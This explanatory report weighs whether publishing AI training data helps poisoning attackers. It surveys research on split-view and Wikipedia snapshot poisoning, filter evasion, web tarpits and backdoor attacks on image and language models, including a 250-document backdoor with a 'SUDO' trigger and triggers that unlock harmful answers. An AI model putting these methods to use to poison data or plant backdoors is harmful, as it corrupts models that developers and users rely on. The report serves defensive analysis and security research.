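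An AI developer can do little about this by keeping its sources secret. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes Wikipedia's snapshot schedule, and attackers can assume that developers use the articles. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) notes that Wikipedia is in nearly all pretraining mixtures and often gets extra weight. The developer can still withhold which snapshot it will train on. Without knowing which snapshot that is, an attacker has to repeat the edit before each one, which gives Wikipedia's editors more chances to notice.

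Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the pretraining data for Olmo 3. An attacker who captured 6.5% of those articles would control about 0.004% of all documents in the corpus, before counting any extra weight given to Wikipedia in training.

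### Two fixes that change disclosure in opposite directions

Hashes prevent split-view poisoning. The makers of the list publish a hash of each picture as they first saw it, and the program that downloads the dataset discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. An attacker who buys a domain on the list can't produce a different picture with the same hash.

This precaution is so ordinary that the paper's peer reviewers complained that the attack works only where people have left it out. Carlini and colleagues replied that the makers of large datasets had been leaving it out for a decade. After the team warned them, the makers of six datasets added hashes: LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B, and Google's two Conceptual Captions sets. The team also added an optional hash check to the download tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But three more datasets, including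 one for the Falcon language models, came out after the paper first appeared, and none had hashes when the team revised the paper in 2024.

Dataset makers have reason to hesitate over hash checks, which also reject pictures with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the smaller Conceptual Captions set, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The sites had altered the other 1.8 million, and resizing a picture or saving it in a new format is enough to change its hash. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the pictures still available. The makers of LAION-400M added hashes but let users decide whether to check them.

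For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed changing the timing. The snapshot program could copy articles in random order over a full day, so that nobody could predict when it would reach a particular page. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to reverse a bad edit, so a single edit made at a random time would escape the snapshot with a chance of roughly

$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 0.90$$

The remaining 10% isn't comparable to the 6.5% that an attacker could capture under the existing schedule. The 6.5% is a cautious minimum, while the 10% is based on an average that a few very slow corrections pull up.

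Wikimedia could instead hold each snapshot for a day before release and apply any corrections trusted editors make in that time. Editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a day's delay would cut the share that survives from 50% to 10%. The team told Wikimedia about the problem and both remedies, and Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability. Neither remedy would stop someone who writes changes too subtle for editors to spot, or who picks articles that few people watch.

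Adding hashes means publishing more about the data. Randomising the order keeps attackers from knowing in advance when data will be copied. Only the order itself has to stay secret, like a crawl date or a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, so Wikimedia could announce the method without weakening it. Holding the snapshot for a day needs no secret, because an attacker who knows the schedule still has to get past the review.

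The hash fix also shows that disclosing more doesn't always increase risk. A list of addresses without hashes leaves its users more exposed than a short summary would. Adding hashes reduces that risk, as does releasing the full dataset so that users don't have to download it from the original sites. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the field needed more transparency. They wanted a public record of addresses, captions and hashes so that users could confirm that everyone had received the same dataset and report expired addresses. A developer that is the only one downloading the data on its list can get the same protection from hashes it keeps private.

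### What has happened since

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of earlier split-view poisoning by searching for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now returned different pictures. They found one in the smaller Conceptual Captions dataset, but its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about three-quarters of the domains returned at least one altered picture, so the team checked only a sample of a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. They could have missed an attack on another dataset or through a domain outside the sample.

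No confirmed case of either attack appears to have come to light since then. No one seems to have repeated the measurements of expired domains either, so the best available prices date from 2023. The share of LAION-400M that an attacker could buy has probably grown, because older lists had more expired domains, but users who check the hashes are now safe.

In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *AI Data Security*, guidance written with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. The guidance repeats the $60 estimate, according to BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*. It names the data supply chain as one of three main risks, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). It also recommends hash checks and recommends that dataset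 makers download their sources again at regular intervals. The official security advice on address lists therefore favours publishing more.

People have got deliberately bad text into training data by other means. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI run on websites to interfere with crawlers. Some are tarpits, which lead a crawler through an endless maze of generated nonsense. Another, Poison Fountain, serves fluent text and code with deliberate errors. The team searched Common Crawl for eight web addresses that Reddit users had named as serving such material. For the first half of 2026, the archive held 564 different documents from three of the eight.

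Zhang and colleagues then searched two monthly sections of FineWeb, a public dataset made from Common Crawl. Among more than 443 million documents, they found one page from a tarpit called Nepenthes. Tarpit operators didn't need a developer's source list, because they put the material on their own sites and waited for crawlers. The team didn't train any models on the material, so they didn't test whether it would harm one. One page among hundreds of millions would be unlikely to have a noticeable effect.

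### Does knowing the filters help poison survive?

After a crawler has copied a page, the poisoned text still has to get through filtering and duplicate removal. Developers sometimes publish these steps in great detail. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), for example, documents a filter that removes web pages with a perplexity below 10 or above 1,000. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so the filter removes very repetitive pages and gibberish. An attacker could test a page against those limits before posting it.

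Graf and colleagues came closest to measuring what such knowledge is worth. Their attacker posts comments on other people's websites and doesn't know which pages a developer will collect. To avoid harming real sites, the team worked with archived pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with poison, and ran the results through the filters that the Allen Institute had published for Olmo 3. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts the text from a page kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters:

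$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attempt on a random page therefore succeeds about 0.13% of the time. To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which was enough for a backdoor in one set of experiments, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. The real success rate may be lower, because fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment sections accepted comments from people without an account, and the team couldn't see whether the live sites had defences against automated posting.

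The team also tested whether an attacker could use the published filters to improve those odds. A language model wrote comments containing various false claims, received the filters' results, and rewrote the comments over several rounds. Survival didn't increase significantly, probably because the filters evaluate a whole page and a comment is only a small part of it. Pages with their original comments survived the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned ones, so the filters would have removed most of the poisoned pages anyway.

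That result covers one way of using the information. If a comment's survival depends on the page around it, an attacker would gain more from knowing which pages got through last time. They could learn this from a released corpus or a full address list. In the simulation, about 4% of comments posted on pages with comment sections reached the corpus, so an attacker who could pick only pages where every comment got in would need about 25 times fewer comments. The real gain would be smaller, because pages change and site owners delete spam. Graf and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured how far attackers could exploit what open developers publish.

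Someone who controls a whole page can adapt it more freely to get past filters. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the page layout of a blogger's home-made tarpit, filled it with generated nonsense, and ran it through public filtering systems. FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of the pages when paragraphs ended in full stops, but only 16.4% when they didn't. The filters for the DCLM dataset kept none of the punctuated pages. Shortening the paragraphs got 4.4% of pages past DCLM's filters but cut survival under FineWeb to 0.3%. Knowing which system a developer uses could therefore make a large difference to an attacker who owns the page, such as the buyer of an expired domain.

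Many attackers wouldn't need that knowledge, because ordinary-looking poison survives filtering about as often as ordinary text. The blogger's tarpit pages passed FineWeb's filters 69.1% of the time. Poison Fountain's code passed the public filters for StarCoder2, a model trained on code, 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for unfiltered code from real projects. When Zhang and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 66.5% of the poisoned files contained errors such as broken logic or calls to functions that don't exist. They also tested three poisoning attacks that other researchers had shown to work on models, and the poisoned examples survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of clean ones.

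The filters in these tests check whether text is well formed, not whether it is true or safe. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found the same weakness in a quality classifier that used Wikipedia articles as its model of good writing. The classifier removed 15% of all sentences but kept 93.5% of the harmful ones. Keeping such a filter secret protects a developer mainly against attackers whose text looks odd.

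Details of duplicate removal are most useful to an attacker who plants the same text in many places. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a public training dataset, documents that its makers deliberately kept near-copies from different sources because removing them can discard good data. An attacker could infer that a lightly altered text might enter that corpus more than once. But an attacker who writes new text each time doesn't need to know the policy. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, duplicate removal made no difference to the comments. Zhang and colleagues found that 14 copies of Poison Fountain pages in Common Crawl were all different documents, because the service generates a new one for every visitor. The blogger's tarpit reused a small stock of pages, and its 179 copies came down to 55 after duplicates were removed.

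Attackers would find it more useful to know whether a developer has a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, as some do. Graf and colleagues simulated this step with four kinds of poisoned documents. Claims that one company was better than its rival survived rewriting in 65.3% of documents, but strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%. In documents meant to teach a model to answer harmful requests when a prompt contained a trigger, the harmful content survived 70.0% of the time and the trigger only 6.7%. If a developer disclosed that it rewrites its web data, attackers would learn that plain false claims are much more likely to survive than backdoors. Some might then give up on backdoors, which would benefit the developer.

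These studies show that well-written poison can pass several public filters without special preparation. None of them tested a company's private filters, which may be stricter.

### An address list, a domain list and a summary

A list of web addresses gives an attacker the most help in getting data into a training set. For image datasets, it identifies the lapsed domains, the number of images on each, and their captions. For text datasets, it identifies individual pages that the developer has used before and that outsiders may be able to edit.

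An attacker with only a list of domains could still find the lapsed ones, but would have to buy them without knowing how much data each supplies. LAION-400M spreads its 408 million pictures over about 5.6 million domains, an average of 73 each. If a lapsed domain costs $10 and supplies an average number of pictures, an attacker with $1,000 could buy 100 domains and control about 7,300 pictures. With the full address list, the same money bought at least 204,000, or 28 times as many. The domain list also wouldn't include the captions, which Carlini and colleagues used to choose pictures for their targeted attacks. A list of only the largest domains, such as European rules require, would probably reveal fewer lapsed sites, because big websites seldom let their names expire. It could still point attackers to forums and other large sites where anyone can write.

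A summary by category doesn't identify any site, but it might help an attacker choose what kind of material to plant. That choice mattered in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Poison Fountain's code survived filtering far more often than its text, which got through between 0.1% and 50.8% of the time, depending on the filters. But an attacker could easily guess without a summary that a language model learns from code.

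## How much does knowing the training set strengthen a poisoning attack?

Poison that gets into a corpus and past its filters still has to change the finished model. Seeing the rest of the training data might help an attacker achieve this. The experiments below, published between 2018 and 2023, come closest to measuring that advantage. Attackers who had only similar data of their own did about as well as fully informed ones in some tests, and roughly half as well in others.

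### Poison computed from data and poison written by hand

In a data-dependent attack, the attacker computes the poison from the clean training data or from a model trained on it. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, describe an attack of this kind on image classifiers. The victim takes an existing network that someone has already trained on pictures, and trains a new classifier on top of it with a small set of extra pictures. The attacker wants the classifier to mistake one particular picture of a frog for a ship. They take five pictures of ships and alter each one slightly, until the network's representations of the five average out to its representation of the frog:

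$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_5} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\left\| \phi_i(x_t) - \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \phi_i(x_j) \right\|^2}{\left\| \phi_i(x_t) \right\|^2}$$

Here $x_t$ is the frog, $x_1$ to $x_5$ are the altered ships, and $\phi_i(x)$ is the list of numbers network $i$ uses to represent picture $x$. Each altered ship has to stay close enough to its original that a person would still label it a ship. The attacker doesn't have the victim's network, so they train $m$ substitutes (18 in the main test) and look for poisons that work on all of them.

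The clean data affects this formula only through $\phi_i$, because the attacker trains the substitutes on whatever data they have. If the substitutes represent pictures differently from the victim's network, the five ships may surround the frog in the substitutes' representations but not in the victim's.

Poison transfers if it works on a surrogate model and also on the victim's model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) derived an upper bound on how well such an attack can do, and used it to derive three measures connected to the complexity of the models. Transfer therefore depends on more than what the attacker knows about the data.

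A data-independent attack instead uses a trigger designed by hand. In one standard version, BadNets, the attacker puts a small pattern on ordinary pictures and changes their labels. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, tested BadNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They added the pattern to 25 of the 50,000 training pictures and labelled them as birds. The trained model then classed 88% of other pictures as birds when they carried the pattern. Choosing the pattern required no knowledge of the other 49,975 training pictures.

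Anyone who checks the labels can detect this attack by noticing a truck labelled as a bird. When Zeng and colleagues put the pattern only on real pictures of birds, the success rate fell to 2.6%, because the model could recognise the birds without the pattern. To get above 90%, they had to alter 70% of the bird pictures, or about 3,500. That lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary birds from 94% to around 85%, which might alert the victim. An attacker who computes the poison hopes to succeed with far fewer examples and correct labels, so knowledge of the data could be most useful for that kind of attack.

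### One attack at several levels of knowledge

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework for varying what an attacker knows one part at a time. FAIL stands for features, algorithms, instances and leverage. Features are the properties of each example that the model uses, and instances are the training examples. Leverage, the set of features the attacker can change, is a form of capability.

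They applied the framework to StingRay, their own data-dependent attack. The attacker finds training examples that resemble the target and already have the label the attacker wants. The attacker then copies some of the target's features into these examples, adds them to the training set of a surrogate model, and repeats this until the surrogate gets the target wrong. Finally, the attacker plants the altered examples in the victim's data.

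Suciu and colleagues first attacked an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. An attacker with all 50,000 succeeded against 70 of 100 targets, and one with only 35,000 of them succeeded against 68. Other attackers had 80% of the classifier's training pictures and added different pictures of the same kind. They succeeded 69% of the time with 45,000 pictures in total and 62% of the time with 50,000.

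With 100 attacks in each test, a rate near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so even the drop to 62% could be chance. Random variation in training also visibly affected the results. The fully informed attacker expected to hit 78 targets, based on a surrogate with the same design and data as the victim's model, but hit 70. Suciu and colleagues concluded that keeping the training examples secret gave this classifier only "limited resilience".

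To explain the lowest figure, Suciu and colleagues suggested that StingRay's altered copies of existing examples may work better when the originals are also in the victim's training set. An attacker with more outside pictures is more likely to start from one that the victim never used. If that is right, a few specific examples may matter more than the rest of the dataset, but they left the question of which ones a developer should hide to later work.

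Secrecy clearly weakened attacks on the second system, Drebin, which detects malicious Android apps. The attacker wants a malicious app to pass as harmless, so they submit harmless apps that share ten of its features, such as permission to read the phone's contacts. Suciu and colleagues ran 1,717 of these attacks at each level of knowledge. An attacker with all 85,148 training apps succeeded 50% of the time, and one with a tenth of them succeeded 27% of the time.

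Other attackers had none of the victim's apps and used different ones from the same general population. Attackers with 8,514 of these apps succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 27% for attackers with the same number of the victim's own apps. Attackers with 43,865 similar apps succeeded 29% of the time, so a large collection of similar apps was slightly more useful than a leak of a tenth of the real training set.

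Knowing less also made attackers overconfident. The attacker with a tenth of the victim's apps succeeded 69% of the time against its own surrogate but only 27% of the time against the real detector. The fully informed attacker's estimate exactly matched its real success rate. A reliable estimate would help an attacker who has to wait months for the next version of a model, because they could use it to decide which attempts to abandon before planting anything.

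Hiding the features protected the detector much more than hiding the apps did. Attackers who knew 60% of the 545,333 features succeeded 12% of the time, and those who knew 20% succeeded 3% of the time. The list of features describes how the developer processes each app, so a developer could release all its training apps without releasing the list. This result applies less to language models, which learn from the text itself, so their developers have no hand-made list of features to hide.

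Attackers also succeeded less often when they were limited in what they could change. With full knowledge of the training set, they succeeded 32% of the time instead of 50% when they could alter only the features declared in an app's manifest file. Suciu and colleagues also attacked a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit, based partly on Twitter posts. These attackers knew everything about the system but could change only the Twitter data, and succeeded 6% of the time.

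### Substitutes trained on other pictures

Aghakhani and colleagues varied how much the attacker knew about the data used to pretrain the victim's network. In one test, the victim pretrained its network on 24,000 images from CIFAR-10, and the attacker trained substitute networks on 24,000 different images from the same collection. The attack succeeded 20–25% of the time. In the main test, where the attacker had the victim's whole pretraining set, the best-known version of the attack succeeded about 47% of the time.

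The loss of knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Both sides trained on 48,000 pictures in the main test but only half as many in the other, and better-trained networks may be easier to attack this way. Aghakhani and colleagues also tested an overlap of 50%, but reported the results mainly as a comparison with an older attack, Convex Polytope. The strongest version of Bullseye Polytope beat the older attack by an average of 9.27 percentage points at that overlap, but Bullseye Polytope was hardly any better when there was no overlap. Its advantage seems to have depended on the attacker having at least some of the victim's training data.

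Even the attacker with no overlap had a closer match to the training data than most real attackers could collect, because the other half of CIFAR-10 contains the same ten classes in the same proportions and style. But the attackers in all of these tests knew nothing about the 500 pictures the victim used to train the new classifier, apart from the five they had poisoned.

An attacker who doesn't know the training set could try to compensate by adding more poisoned pictures. In a separate test, three poisoned pictures gave a success rate of 28%, five gave 42.5% and ten gave 57.75%. Aghakhani and colleagues didn't repeat this for an attacker whose data had no overlap with the training set, so it isn't clear how many extra pictures would close the gap. If the effect were similar, doubling the number of poisoned pictures would recover much of the success rate lost to secrecy.

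### Attackers who see one class, or one source

Developers often combine data from many suppliers, and each supplier knows its own part best. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system trained on photos from its users. A malicious user has plenty of photos of their own face but doesn't know who else is in the dataset.

The Narcissus attack is designed for this attacker. In the CIFAR-10 test, the attacker had the bird pictures but none from the other nine classes. The attacker trained a surrogate model on Tiny-ImageNet, a public dataset that shares no classes with CIFAR-10, and then briefly on the bird pictures. The attacker then searched for a faint pattern that increased the surrogate's confidence in classifying birds as birds, and added it to 25 bird pictures without changing their labels. After the victim's model had trained on these pictures, the attacker could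 add a stronger copy of the pattern to a picture of anything else, and the model would classify it as a bird.

This worked 97.36% of the time. Zeng and colleagues didn't test an attacker with the full training set, but full access could have added at most 2.64 percentage points. When they skipped the surrogate's training on birds, so that it had seen only Tiny-ImageNet, the attack still worked 85.88% of the time. The attacker still had some knowledge of the data, because it used bird pictures to compute the pattern. The success rate was highest when the surrogate trained on birds for five rounds, and it fell to 83.80% at fifteen.

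The result held on other datasets. Narcissus succeeded 99.89% of the time against a system that recognised 83 public figures, with three altered photographs among 12,454. It succeeded 85.81% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with 50 altered pictures.

Zeng and colleagues also tested three earlier clean-label attacks that used examples from the whole training set. With the same 25 pictures on CIFAR-10, these attacks succeeded between 3.21% and 6.00% of the time. They used arbitrary triggers, which usually need much more poison to work. The results show that a better method can help an attacker more than a complete copy of the data, but they don't show that knowing the data is useless, since they compare different attacks.

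Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* that limited access also weakens attacks with handwritten triggers. They considered attackers who had few pictures to poison, pictures from only some classes, or pictures in a different style from the rest of the training set. In each case, attacks succeeded less often as access shrank, and the drop was largest for Blended, which lays a faint image over the whole picture.

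Li and colleagues attribute this to the model learning the trigger together with the ordinary content of the poisoned pictures. If the attacker can put a trigger only on pictures of cats, the model may respond to it less reliably on a truck than on a cat. So a data-independent attack can still depend on the data in one way, because the attacker needs suitable examples to put the trigger on.

An attacker with the full training set could get round this problem by training a model on that data and using it to compute a trigger strong enough to outweigh the ordinary content of the picture. Li and colleagues showed that an attacker could compute such triggers without the full training set by using CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with captions. In a test with few poisoned pictures on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, two triggers computed with CLIP succeeded 98.4% and 98.8% of the time,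 compared with 87.8% for BadNets and 82.5% for Blended.

These restrictions limit both what an attacker can see and what they can alter. Someone who supplies only pictures of cats can't poison the truck images, even if the developer publishes all of them. Some of the losses Li and colleagues measured would therefore remain after full disclosure.

### Full knowledge and proxy data for a language model

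*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) makes the most direct comparison for language models. The attacker publishes a corrupted copy of a pretrained model instead of poisoning data that the victim collects. The victim then downloads the model and fine-tunes it on clean data. Fine-tuning may erase the backdoor, and knowing the fine-tuning data could help the attacker prevent this.

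Their method, RIPPLe, trains the corrupted model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_P(\theta) + \beta \max\!\left(0,\; -\nabla \mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)\right).$$

$\mathcal{L}_P$ is small when the backdoor works, and $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ is small when the model does well on the victim's fine-tuning task. The two gradients, written with $\nabla$, show how each loss changes as the parameters $\theta$ change. If they point in opposite directions, fine-tuning will weaken the backdoor, so the second term adds a penalty scaled by $\beta$. An attacker who can't see the victim's data computes the second gradient from a proxy, a dataset for the same task from another source.

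A stronger version, RIPPLES, also associates the trigger words with the desired answer before training begins. The triggers were rare strings such as "cf" and "mn". The attacker replaces the model's internal representation of each one with the average representation of ten words associated with that answer, such as positive words for a model that judges reviews.

Kurita and colleagues tested the attacks on BERT, a language model from 2018. For the first task, the victim fine-tuned it to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The attacker had either the victim's own dataset or one of three proxies: longer film reviews from IMDb, Yelp reviews, or Amazon reviews. With any of these four datasets, RIPPLES made the model label every negative sentence containing a trigger as positive. A simpler method without the penalty also flipped 100% of these sentences when the attacker had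 the victim's dataset, Yelp or Amazon, but only 14.5% with IMDb, even though IMDb looks like the closest match to the victim's data.

For a model that detects offensive posts, the simpler method's success rate fell from 99.2% with the victim's data to 74.2% and 79.5% with two proxy datasets. The rate for RIPPLES, the improved attack, fell from 100% to 96.7% with one proxy and stayed at 100% with the other. RIPPLES therefore removed most of the advantage of knowing the data.

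On spam, knowing the fine-tuning data mainly helped the attacker avoid notice. RIPPLES got 57.8% of spam emails past the filter with the real data and 60.5% with a proxy dataset. But using the proxy damaged the filter's ordinary performance, lowering its F1 score, which reflects both missed spam and false alarms, to 68.8 out of 100, compared with 98.8 using the real data. A victim who tested the damaged filter before using it would probably reject it.

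The victim's training settings could matter more than the attacker's knowledge. When the victim made larger adjustments at each step of fine-tuning and used smaller batches of examples, RIPPLES with full knowledge of the review data fell 37 percentage points, from 100% to 63.1%. With the three proxies instead of that data, it reached between 50.0% and 55.8%, a further drop of 7 to 13 points. Preparing the attack with the victim's settings didn't help, so the protection didn't depend on keeping them secret. However, these settings made the victim's model somewhat less accurate on clean reviews.

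### The results compared

A dash in the table marks a case for which the researchers gave no comparable figure.

| Attack and source | Fuller knowledge | Success | Partial knowledge | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StingRay, image classifier (Suciu and colleagues) | All 50,000 training pictures | 70% | 35,000 of them | 68% |
| | | | 80% of them, plus others of the same kind | 62–69% |
| StingRay, malware detector (Suciu and colleagues) | All 85,148 training apps | 50% | 8,514 of them | 27% |
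| | | | 43,865 other apps | 29% |
| Bullseye Polytope (Aghakhani and colleagues) | All of the network's pretraining pictures | About 47% | None of them, but similar pictures (smaller training sets on both sides) | 20–25% |
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10 (Zeng and colleagues) | – | – | One class of ten, plus unrelated public pictures | 97.4% |
| Handwritten triggers, CIFAR-100 (Li and colleagues) | – | – | Few pictures to poison | 82.5–87.8% |
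| Triggers computed with CLIP, CIFAR-100 (Li and colleagues) | – | – | Few pictures to poison | 98.4–98.8% |
| RIPPLES, film reviews (Kurita and colleagues) | Victim's fine-tuning data | 100% | Three proxies | 100% |
| RIPPLES, film reviews, harsher fine-tuning (Kurita and colleagues) | Victim's fine-tuning data | 63.1% | Three proxies | 50.0–55.8% |
| RIPPLES, offensive posts (Kurita and colleagues) | Victim's fine-tuning data | 100% | Two proxies | 96.7–100% |
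| RIPPLES, spam (Kurita and colleagues) | Victim's fine-tuning data | 57.8% | One proxy | 60.5%, with a damaged model |

These figures concern the last factor in the product formula for an attack's chance of success, the chance that surviving poison changes the model. Disclosure could multiply that factor by at most the fuller-knowledge rate divided by the partial-knowledge rate. That ratio is about 1.7 (50/29) for the malware detector when the partial-knowledge attacker had collected 43,865 other apps. It is about 2 for Bullseye Polytope and 1 for RIPPLES on film reviews under ordinary fine-tuning. All three are smaller than the fourfold gain from a source list in the invented example of the 20 websites.

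That gain would come from releasing the full dataset, or from naming one that anyone can download. A summary by category would usually add much less. Kurita and colleagues' attacker needed to know only that the victim was fine-tuning a model to judge reviews, and Narcissus requires a similarly general idea of the task. A developer has trouble hiding the general task of a product it sells. The task of a large general-purpose model reveals less about its training data, so a summary could help an attacker more in choosing a proxy.

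### Limits of the evidence

Most researchers who design poisoning attacks test only the white-box worst case, in which the attacker has full knowledge. Kurita and colleagues, who also tested attacks without the training data, cite Kerckhoffs's principle as a reason to include the worst case. But a paper that reports 90% success with full knowledge doesn't show whether an attacker without the data would succeed 89% of the time or 9%, so neither side in the dispute over disclosure can use it as evidence. Suciu and colleagues reviewed earlier attacks and found that some papers didn't specify what the attacker was assumed to know.

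High success rates can also depend on conditions that have little to do with the attacker's knowledge, and having the full training set does little good if the attack fails for another reason. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) tested published attacks under the same conditions and found many of them fragile. According to Aghakhani and colleagues, who discuss an early version of that benchmark, the Witches' Brew attack succeeded 26% of the time against a model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, while all the others, including Bullseye Polytope, succeeded less than 3% of the time. These other attacks were mostly designed for victims who start from an existing network.

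The table may also understate how much secrecy protects private data, such as hospital records or a company's internal documents. Most of the partial-knowledge attackers were researchers with good substitutes for the victim's data, drawn from the same collection or from established datasets for the same task. An attacker might find nothing nearly as close to private data, so disclosing even a sample could help considerably. The malware results are consistent with this, since attacks there were more successful when the attacker could collect more similar data.

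The experiments are also old and small by 2026 standards. The models they attacked were trained on tens of thousands of pictures, apps or sentences, far less than a modern pretraining corpus. An attacker can download much of the same public web as a developer, so a surrogate dataset for a language model may overlap heavily with the real one. But few attackers could afford to train a surrogate model on that much text, even with a perfect copy of the corpus, so attacks on the pretraining of large language models mostly use handwritten poison.

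## Do attacks on large language models depend on knowing the corpus?

Attackers who write poison by hand can design it without the clean data, but they must decide how much to plant. Until 2025, research on poisoning a model's pretraining usually expressed that amount as a share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. If an attack's success depended on that share, an attacker would need to know roughly how large the corpus was, which many developers keep secret, and would have to plant more poison as the corpus grew.

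In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested this assumption. Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the size of the corpus.

### The same 250 documents in small and large corpora

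The team trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

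The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests can't be measured then, because a model answers those requests anyway until safety training teaches it to refuse.

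Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the outputs. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor failed at all of them. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote normally.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. As a share of the smallest and largest models' training text, that is

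$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \text{ billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

Poisoned documents appeared about once every 48 million tokens in the smallest model's training data and about once every billion tokens in the largest's. One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. But the number of poisoned documents needed also stayed roughly the same when the team changed only the amount of text. In the charts in Anthropic's announcement of the study, the 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether its corpus was half, the same as or double the usual size.

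The attacker in these experiments needed to know almost nothing about the rest of the data. Each poisoned document did begin with ordinary text from the training collection, but text from any public web page would probably have worked as well. The team didn't compare the two.

### What the size of the corpus is worth to an attacker

Suppose a backdoor did require a fixed share $s$ of the corpus. With $N$ tokens in the corpus and $L$ tokens in each poisoned document, the attacker would have to plant

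$$k = \frac{sN}{L}$$

documents. At a share of 0.1% and the study's average of 1,680 tokens per document, that is about 7,100 documents for the smallest corpus and 155,000 for the largest. An attacker who guessed the size wrongly could plant 20 times too few. If 250 documents are enough in both cases, $N$ drops out of the calculation, and a developer that publishes the size of its corpus tells this attacker nothing useful.

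Fine-tuning gave nearly the same result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a trigger. They varied the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 and fitted a formula to the results:

$$S \approx 0.86 \, N^{-0.86^{k}}$$

$S$ is the share of triggered requests that the model answered, $N$ is now the number of training examples, and $k$ is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 to succeed 80% of the time, and about 34 among 100,000. The team warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is best treated as a summary of the results at the sizes they tested.

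The training settings mattered more than the amount of data. In another test, the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success stayed between 50 and 90 when the team varied the total number of examples a hundredfold. It ranged from 20 to 90 when they varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the model. Disclosing the training data wouldn't reveal the learning rate.

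Corpus size still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\epsilon$ of the pretraining tokens and compared each model with an unpoisoned twin on clean text. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ are fitted numbers that depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. Because $\epsilon$ is a share, the same amount of poison does less damage in a larger corpus, and an attacker would need to know the corpus's size to plan the damage. But Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than researchers who study backdoors, and few outsiders could plant that much in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Hiding its size therefore protects mainly against an attack that is already impractical.

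### Early, late or evenly spread

An attacker who knew the order in which a model would see its training data might try to exploit it. Souly and colleagues tested whether the timing of poison matters, using Pythia, a family of open models whose makers published copies saved throughout training. They took copies of the 6.9-billion-parameter model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches, and continued training each on batches of entirely poisoned text. The backdoor, a switch from English to German, took hold after about four batches each time.

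The backdoor faded slowly once the model resumed training on clean text, so poison added late in training has less time to wear off. But a model poisoned earlier had time to stop reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which makes the backdoor harder for a tester to find by accident.

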